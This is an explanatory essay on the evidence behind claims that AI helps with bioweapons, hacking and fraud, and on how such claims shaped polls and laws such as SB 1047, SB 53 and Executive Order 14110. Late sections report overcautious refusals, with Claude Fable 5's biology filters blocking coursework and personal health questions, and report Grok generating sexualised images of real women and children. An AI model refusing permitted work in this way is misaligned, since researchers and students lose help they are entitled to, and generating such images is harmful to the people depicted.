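*Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, examines a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The policy paper argued that some highly capable future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk and checked whether the source showed two things: that a model gives people something they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons.

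1a3orn found no good evidence for either. The policy paper cited OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds, but according to the documentation, the compounds were publicly available online. It also cited warnings from Anthropic that included no data. For the claim that models could make biological weapons more accessible to non-experts, it cited a paper that called the comparison with search engines "an open question". The only experiment the policy paper cited on whether chatbots could help non-scientists cause a pandemic was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group.

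Many people who replied accepted this criticism of the evidence, including one of the policy paper's co-authors. 1a3orn had criticised a second experiment for the same flaw, and one of its co-authors agreed that a comparison with Google would have made it much more rigorous. This co-author also accepted that the experiment didn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but maintained that future models would.

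Other replies pointed out that 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper. The paper said that developers should assess each model and withhold it if the risks outweighed the benefits, but the essay's opening lines described the paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. A footnote in the paper also said that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but objected that the paper described dangers from models that might be many years away and then recommended action soon.

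In the essay's most serious charge, 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that had supported several of the organisations in the chain, might have wanted studies "good enough to include in a policy paper as a footnote". A researcher at another organisation it funded replied that Open Philanthropy had never asked for particular results or, with one exception, particular projects. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher argued that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to biological weapons.

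1a3orn documented the weak citations, but "propaganda" is a conjecture about motive. About three months later, RAND published an exercise that did have a comparison group and found no significant benefit from chatbots, which shows that research on this question could produce a reassuring answer. Later desk trials found real benefits for novices, which supports the co-author's forecast but doesn't make the 2023 citations any stronger.

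### Who gains from alarm

Security vendors have a commercial interest in people fearing attacks. The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware had four authors, two of whom worked for a security company that was funding the research. That interest is documented, but nobody has shown that it affected the figure, and careless counting alone would have been enough to produce it.

Urgency helps advocates and officials win attention, money and votes for a law. Greg Casar overstated the September biology cases when he spoke of companies blocking "weapons of mass destruction". He may have done so for political effect, but someone who sincerely thought the danger was urgent might have said the same, so this explanation too is conjecture.

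The most common accusation is against the AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to write rules in its favor. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

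Critics with very different politics from his have made related arguments, which lead to different predictions. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) says that such stories generate press coverage and impress investors. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) argues that the press's obsession with doomsday distracts from regulators' failure.

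| Theory | Prediction | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | Companies play up danger but avoid restrictions that cost them sales | The Mythos Preview announcement brought Anthropic enormous publicity | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale; OpenAI summed up GPT-4's effect as "at most a mild uplift" |
| Distraction | Companies talk about remote catastrophes and keep quiet about present harms | Companies choose which cases of misuse to publish | Their threat reports describe fraud and hacking by their own users |
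| Regulatory capture | Companies seek rules that hurt competitors more than themselves | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for regulation, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up | He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, which would include Anthropic's |

The best evidence against the sales theory is harm to a company's own business, especially harm it chose to accept. Anthropic's biology filters annoyed paying customers, and the company could have loosened them. Anthropic also took Fable 5 down after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. In the guest post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist says they think the company's own rhetoric helped bring this about. The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence of motive, because a company that had exaggerated for profit could also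 have misjudged the government's response.

Voluntary restrictions don't rule out a marketing motive, because a company may accept lower sales now to earn the trust of officials and large customers. But if critics count both profits and losses as signs of a marketing plan, no evidence could count against their theory.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers two further objections: company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Both are good arguments against the idea that companies invented the fear. However, the survey result concerns extinction and loss of control, so it doesn't show that independent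 experts agree with a company's claims about hackers or biological weapons.

The capture theory is the hardest to test because whether a rule favours large companies depends on its details. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, warns against letting the companies decide how the government will regulate them. Amodei's call that month for slower development is ambiguous evidence, because slowing down would cost Anthropic money but could also protect its lead. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, nearly reverses Sacks's accusation, arguing that companies talk endlessly about risk while blocking binding rules. Different companies may do different things, but one company can't both seek and block the same rule.

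Commercial interests plausibly influence which dangers AI companies publicise and how they word them, but the evidence doesn't support the much less plausible claim that companies make up dangers to sell products. For example, Anthropic's heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" overstated the cases beneath it. But a warning that serves a company's interests can still be true, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed.

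### Why people understate dangers

Some public claims understate the risk of misuse because people read a null result as proof of safety. For example, DeepLearning.AI reported that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search", although OpenAI's trial could have detected only very large effects.

People also still cite findings about old models as if they described current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor documented how far published research lags behind the best models. The reassuring December 2024 review of biological risk, for example, was out of date when it appeared in conference proceedings.

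Secrecy has a similar effect, because people discount evidence they can't inspect. Ho and Berg complained that Anthropic had published the thresholds for a biology trial without the scoring scale. The anonymous biologist raises the same problem about Fable 5, asking what data went into its biology tests, what the model answered and how Anthropic graded the answers. The biologist then examined a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available and reported several errors, including a question about which human organ a dataset came from when the genes were from mice. Errors in one benchmark are weak evidence about the quality of the secret tests, but a good reason to ask for an outside check.

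In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, a SecureBio employee explained that researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that this makes errors hard to correct, because someone may have misunderstood an example that others can't see. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws based on secret information should pay trusted critics to work with them. That seems a fair condition for relying on secret evidence, and it would let sceptics check the evidence without giving attackers instructions.

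False alarms may also lead people to dismiss later warnings, though this cause is more speculative. Some people dismissed Mythos Preview because GPT-2, an OpenAI model that was also held back, had turned out to be harmless. Trusting a source less after a false alarm is natural and often reasonable. The studies of news coverage did not test for this effect, so its size is unknown.

### Whether sceptics have motives too

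Lighter rules would benefit many AI companies and their investors. Sacks, who complained that state regulation was damaging start-ups, is a venture capitalist, as 404 Media noted in its report on his attack on Anthropic. The anonymous biologist's post carried advertisements for Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI developers, and quoted its founders' essays to support the argument. Staff at Cohere and Mistral, which both sell AI models, contributed to the reassuring review of December 2024.

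Financial interest does not explain scepticism in general well, because some sceptics have no apparent stake in AI companies and some concede points to the other side. Marx and Bode are hostile to the big technology companies, so they have no obvious wish to spare them regulation. Daniel Stenberg, who called the Mythos Preview announcement a marketing stunt, praised AI tools in the same post. The organisers of the Active Site laboratory trial had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and published the result when it didn't.

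A link between money and scepticism is therefore as speculative as one between money and alarm. Readers learn more by checking a claim than by asking who funded it. A blog post's sponsor, for example, doesn't affect whether a dataset contains mouse genes. Financial interests matter more when readers can't check the claim, as with Anthropic's secret tests or the biologist's assurance that an unnamed expert found certain software disappointing.

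### Why a justified warning can look like exaggeration

People also disagree about what a warning means. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion. If $p$ is the probability of the disaster, $C$ the cost of the precaution and $L$ the loss it would prevent, then the precaution is worth its cost on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{L} = \frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$1\text{ billion}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

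If a disaster that would cost $1 billion has a 1 in 500 chance of happening, the expected loss is $2 million, and an adviser should recommend a precaution that would prevent it for less. But even if nobody took the precaution, 499 of every 500 such warnings would, on average, be followed by no disaster. People who judge the warnings by what usually happens will therefore conclude that the adviser exaggerates, even though a comparison of average costs supports the advice.

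The forecasters who put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% could say both that it almost certainly won't happen and that governments should spend a lot to prevent it. A headline with only one of these statements would sound complacent or alarmist, depending on which one it used.

This reasoning doesn't justify every warning. If the chance in the example were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be only $10,000, far less than the cost of the precaution. People could use this reasoning to justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, so whoever gives the warning needs evidence that the chance is high enough, such as trials of the steps an attacker would have to complete.

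*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects to drastic measures for this reason and recommends general preparation for emergencies instead. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. One reader replied that keeping things as they are is also a decision and can also turn out badly. The reader is right that inaction needs a justification, but that doesn't show how likely the disaster is.

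A warning is much easier to judge if it includes a probability. When Amodei told the Senate in 2023 about "a substantial risk", he gave no figure, so his listeners couldn't tell whether he meant 1% or 50%. Those two probabilities might call for very different precautions.

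## What the public believes, and the effect on law and safety priorities

Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI. They seldom show whether people are mistaken about what criminals or terrorists can do with it, because few pollsters ask questions with checkable answers.

### General worry and beliefs about misuse

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the share who said "too fast" at 63% in February. Another September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

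None of these answers is right or wrong. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity may reasonably be very concerned about it, so worry is not evidence that people's estimates don't match the facts.

Asking people how likely an outcome is comes closer to measuring a testable belief. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this, since a voter can care about a distant danger and still put the cost of living first. The question as Jain reports it also gives no date or probability, so the answers can't be checked against later events.

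Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, infers from a Politico poll that most Americans believe AI company leaders' warnings about the destruction of humanity. But people may share this fear without having got it from those leaders, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them.

Poll answers about AI misuse depend heavily on the question format. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of adults were concerned about such attacks in summer 2025, including 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned. A few months later, 51,993 Americans in a survey commissioned by Anthropic (2026) saw a list of 20 possible harms and flagged the ones that worried them personally. Job loss, mental dependence on AI and misinformation were each flagged by more than half. Every other harm, including criminal use, surveillance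 and terrorism, was flagged by fewer than half. The gap between the two surveys probably doesn't reflect a collapse in public fear of AI crime, since it is easier to agree that a named danger is concerning than to pick it out of a long list.

Answers to both kinds of question suggest that people worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. In Anthropic's survey, respondents cited criminal use and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Fraud is also a prominent concern. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, reports that 37% of respondents to a JL Partners poll put AI-powered fraud among their top three concerns.

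In a poll reported in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, 56% of respondents were confident that they could tell real video from AI-generated video. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024), which combined the results of 56 papers, found that people classified videos correctly about 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. (The two percentages are close by coincidence, since one is a share of people and the other a share of answers.) Many of the confident respondents therefore probably underestimate how easily a fake could fool them, whereas critics of alarmist news coverage worry that people overestimate the threat.

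An Anthropic survey from August 2026 offers some evidence on whether the public misunderstands current AI. It asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of the company's staff mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. They disagreed about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

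The agreement about present abilities is evidence against the idea that the public thinks AI is far more capable than its developers do. But both groups could be making the same mistake, and the published findings concern work and scientific discovery rather than crime or weapons. A pollster could test beliefs about misuse by asking how many of every 100 online crime complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI (about two).

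Survey questions for specialists can also be vague. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon "or will within two to three years". Experts could agree with that statement whether they thought today's models were useless to terrorists or thought an attack was imminent.

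### Misuse claims in the texts of laws

Claims about weapons and hacking have had a documented influence on several major decisions, meaning that the claims appear in the text of a law or in an official's stated reasons. If a scientist briefed officials before they acted but neither source mentions the claim, its influence is an inference.

| Document | Claim about misuse | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
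| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Some models could make it much easier for non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction | Developers report their training plans and red-team results to the government |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Future AI may help to create and spread such weapons | Safety plans, audits, a way to shut models down, and no release at unreasonable risk |
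| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, July 2025 | Models may significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors | Developers assess and reduce four listed risks, including weapons and cyberattacks |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Models may give expert-level help with such weapons | Large developers publish safety frameworks; developers report serious incidents |

#### The 2023 executive order

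President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied reporting duties to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2023). Its first example of such a task was lowering the barrier to weapons. The order didn't say that such a model already existed, and it told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how far AI could help people make these weapons. The government was therefore regulating a suspected risk while still investigating it.

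In October 2023 there was little evidence. The MIT classroom exercise had no control group, and the first published trials comparing people with and without a chatbot came out three months later. The order's claim about non-experts was therefore unsupported as a description of models at the time, but it was a defensible reason to collect information, which was most of what this part of the order did.

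It is less clear who persuaded the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with Rocco Casagrande showing officials his test tubes. That briefing shows that officials heard the claim, but not that it led to the order. There is more direct testimony about a film. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and come away with more to worry about. This is one aide's recollection, though, and the film is mainly about loss of control rather than misuse.

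President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as defunct.

#### Screening of DNA orders

The order's most concrete biological measure concerned screening by companies that make custom DNA, which means checking who the customer is and what they have requested before shipping. The stated reason was that AI "could" substantially increase the risk of misuse.

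Screening DNA orders would be worthwhile even if AI gave attackers no uplift. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that screening was voluntary and that advisers had urged the government for decades to make it mandatory. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used* reports that in 2017 researchers revealed they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA, without help from a chatbot. Judging by the timing, public concern about AI seems to have created an opportunity for this old proposal.

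The resulting framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. Suppliers had to attest that they checked customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders and kept records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The framework did not apply to buyers without federal funding.

In May 2025, President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the DNA screening framework. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed the plan to strengthen screening but said companies also needed incentives to comply. In June 2026, the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* was still reporting on letters that called for DNA screening.

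Meanwhile, the evidence for the AI part of the argument had improved. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* showing that some screening software missed toxin designs that AI had altered. Suppliers then updated the software, and it caught most of the designs. Nobody made the toxins, so the study did not test whether the designs were dangerous, but it did identify a specific weakness that people could use AI to exploit, and a remedy for it.

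#### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. The bill said that future AI "may" enable the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. When the legislature passed it in August 2024, trials by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant help from chatbots with planning a biological attack. Those trials tested models from 2023, so they couldn't refute a claim about future models, but they didn't support it either.

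The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for a chatbot that repeated a public textbook. Critics who said the bill would punish companies for providing what a search engine already provides overlooked this clause.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. The veto is therefore weak evidence that officials had examined the warnings and found them false.

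Both sides claimed public backing. 70% of Californians supported the bill in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, but only 28% did in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Few voters can have known the bill's details, and most were probably reacting to how the question described it.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) stated that evidence that models contribute to weapons risks from novices had grown even since its March draft. Much of this evidence came from the companies. OpenAI, for example, had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI based that forecast on desk tests. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which began that summer, found at most a modest benefit for novices.

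SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, refers to the group's work in its findings. Every step from claim to law is documented in this case. The companies issued warnings, the academics cited them, and the legislature cited the academics. But the law requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. They must publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. If the companies' warnings turn out to be exaggerated, the burden on them will be mostly paperwork, and their incident reports will help to reveal the exaggeration.

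California lawmakers were less careful about elections. In AB 2839, a 2024 law against deceptive election deepfakes, they declared that AI-powered disinformation "will pollute our information ecosystems like never before". This was a forecast presented as fact, and the counts made after the 2024 elections did not support it. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025 for violating free speech. Of these measures, AB 2839 is the clearest case of an overstated misuse claim leading to a restriction on what ordinary people could publish.

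#### The European code

The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists lower barriers to weapons development among the risks of powerful general-purpose models. Negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, when the evidence was as limited as it had been for Biden's order. The code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, came out in July 2025. By then the Virology Capabilities Test and Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 had been published, so the code's drafters had evidence of capability and some evidence of uplift in planning, but no large laboratory trial.

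The code lists human uplift studies as one way to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks and red-team exercises. This improves on laws that state a danger without evidence, but a developer can choose cheaper methods. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta has declined to do so.

#### Company warnings in court

In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026).

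Such statements are good evidence that the leaders knew of a possible danger, or believed in one. They are much weaker evidence of how large it is, because a chief executive who says that something could happen is only describing a possibility, even when a plaintiff quotes the statement. The suit may also give other companies a reason to say less, if lawyers can use a frank warning against the company that gave it. The public would then lose one of its main sources of information about misuse, though it is too early to know whether this will happen.

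### Blocked questions and missing tests

Safeguards have already hindered biologists. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* reports that Claude Fable 5's filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Its anonymous author fears that governments will make such filters compulsory, which would delay new treatments. Fable 5's blocked conversations went to a weaker model, so users often still got some help, but a researcher with a hard problem may need the stronger model.

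Nobody has published a good measure of how much the safeguards hinder scientific work. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that an early version of Anthropic's filters raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points across ordinary traffic. But those refusals could be concentrated in a small group. If 1% of conversations were about biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, the filters would block an additional 38% of biology conversations. To measure the effect on science, a company would have to report how often its filters refuse working biologists and how many of the blocked questions were harmless.

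Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins pointed out in September that no US policy required companies to test their models for biological dangers. Bettelheim and Owens describe the federal system as voluntary consultations between companies and officials. They also report academic researchers' warning that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the tests.

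A student may be unable to ask Fable 5 about her coursework while another company releases a biological model that it has not tested at all. This is bad for both security and science, because a determined attacker can use the least guarded model, while a company's strict filters hinder its honest customers.

The biologist argues that whoever claims a technology is unusually dangerous bears the burden of proof. He or she also argues that people remember the regulations that lasted and forget the bad ones, such as the old American export controls on cryptography. This is a reasonable argument against bans and broad filters, but it is much less persuasive against a duty to test, because without tests nobody can show whether a technology is unusually dangerous. The biologist also says that rules would delay access to the best capabilities by less than a year because Chinese models would catch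 up. That may be true, but defenders can use a few months, as Mozilla did when it repaired Firefox.

A company could instead give verified researchers fuller access. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic wrote in the September threat report that safeguarding such content would require checks on accounts and institutions. Verified access would help many biologists, but it would not resolve the cases in that report, where the users were working scientists and the company still couldn't tell what their research was for.

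Advocates can also find the same report too reassuring. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attempts, and wrote that the risks remain manageable "precisely because" of investment in safeguards and transparency. The report can't establish that, since it covers only what Anthropic caught. The risks may also have been manageable because the work was hard or because the scientists meant no harm.

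### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms

Some critics say warnings about bioweapons and extinction draw attention away from fraud, sexual abuse and other harms that are already happening. The claim can refer to individuals' worries or institutions' actions, and the evidence for each is different.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or stressed AI's benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants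 worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But reading a few headlines differs from following the news for years, and people can state a concern without giving anything up. Legislatures have limited time and police forces have limited staff, so they might neglect fraud even if every citizen worried about both.

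Concern about catastrophic AI risks doesn't appear to have kept lawmakers from acting on present harms. Newsom signed several bills against sexual deepfakes in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress had passed no comparable law on AI and biological weapons. If anything, lawmakers found it easier to act against a harm with identifiable victims.

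That record can't show what would have happened with less talk of catastrophe. Congress might have acted on sexual deepfakes sooner, since sellers were openly offering them in 2023. But general alarm about AI may have helped the bill pass.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team for criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, crimes that critics had expected to be neglected. The government described this change of priorities as a turn towards national security and crime, and did not attribute it to evidence that bias had become less harmful.

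Bad statistics may displace useful work more directly than warnings of catastrophe do. For example, anyone who mistook Amazon's 1.1 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for cases of AI-generated abuse would have misjudged where to send investigators.

### How much evidence should come before rules

Researchers disagree about how much proof a government needs before it regulates. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a *Science* article by 20 scholars, that policy should draw on scientific understanding rather than hype and should help produce evidence faster. They suggest that governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers who look for faults. Several of the scholars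 had also written the California report, which helps to explain why SB 53 is mostly about disclosure.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for "evidence-based" policy can become an excuse for delay. The tobacco industry called for more research for decades while people died from smoking. AI companies control much of the access that outsiders need to study their models, so a government that waits for conclusive evidence lets the companies it regulates influence when, or whether, that evidence arrives. A strict standard of proof would also neglect harms that are hard to measure, however serious they are.

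The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for what they call evidence-seeking policy, including incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers, and Bommasani and colleagues would accept much of that list. It is harder to decide what to do about a rule that restricts a product before anyone has shown it is dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves governments to resolve the "evidence dilemma" of whether to act before the evidence is clear. Some companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger. But a company can loosen a filter the next month, while a legislature may take years to repeal a law. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence before passing a law that is costly and hard to reverse than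 before requiring a company to run a test and publish the result.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, because a model often can't tell what its output is for. A marketing email and a phishing email can use identical wording to ask an employee to open a link. The danger is in the linked page, which an email filter or a browser can check. They also worry that trying to keep powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power, and would fail once similar models became available to everyone.

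A government can adopt their approach without first deciding how much AI helps attackers, which is useful because so many claims in this field are disputed. DNA screening stops a dangerous order whether the customer learned about the sequence from a chatbot or a library. Software repairs and better checks on bank transfers also work against criminals who have never used AI.

Defences outside the AI model work better against some harms than others. Mozilla could fix Firefox within weeks, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and many people would be exposed before it arrived. When Grok was producing sexualised images of real women and children, the quickest remedy was to restrict what it would generate. Removing the images afterwards would not have undone the humiliation. Outside defences also need funding. Years after the horsepox experiment, federal law still did not require a company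 in the United States to screen an order for synthetic DNA from a privately funded customer.
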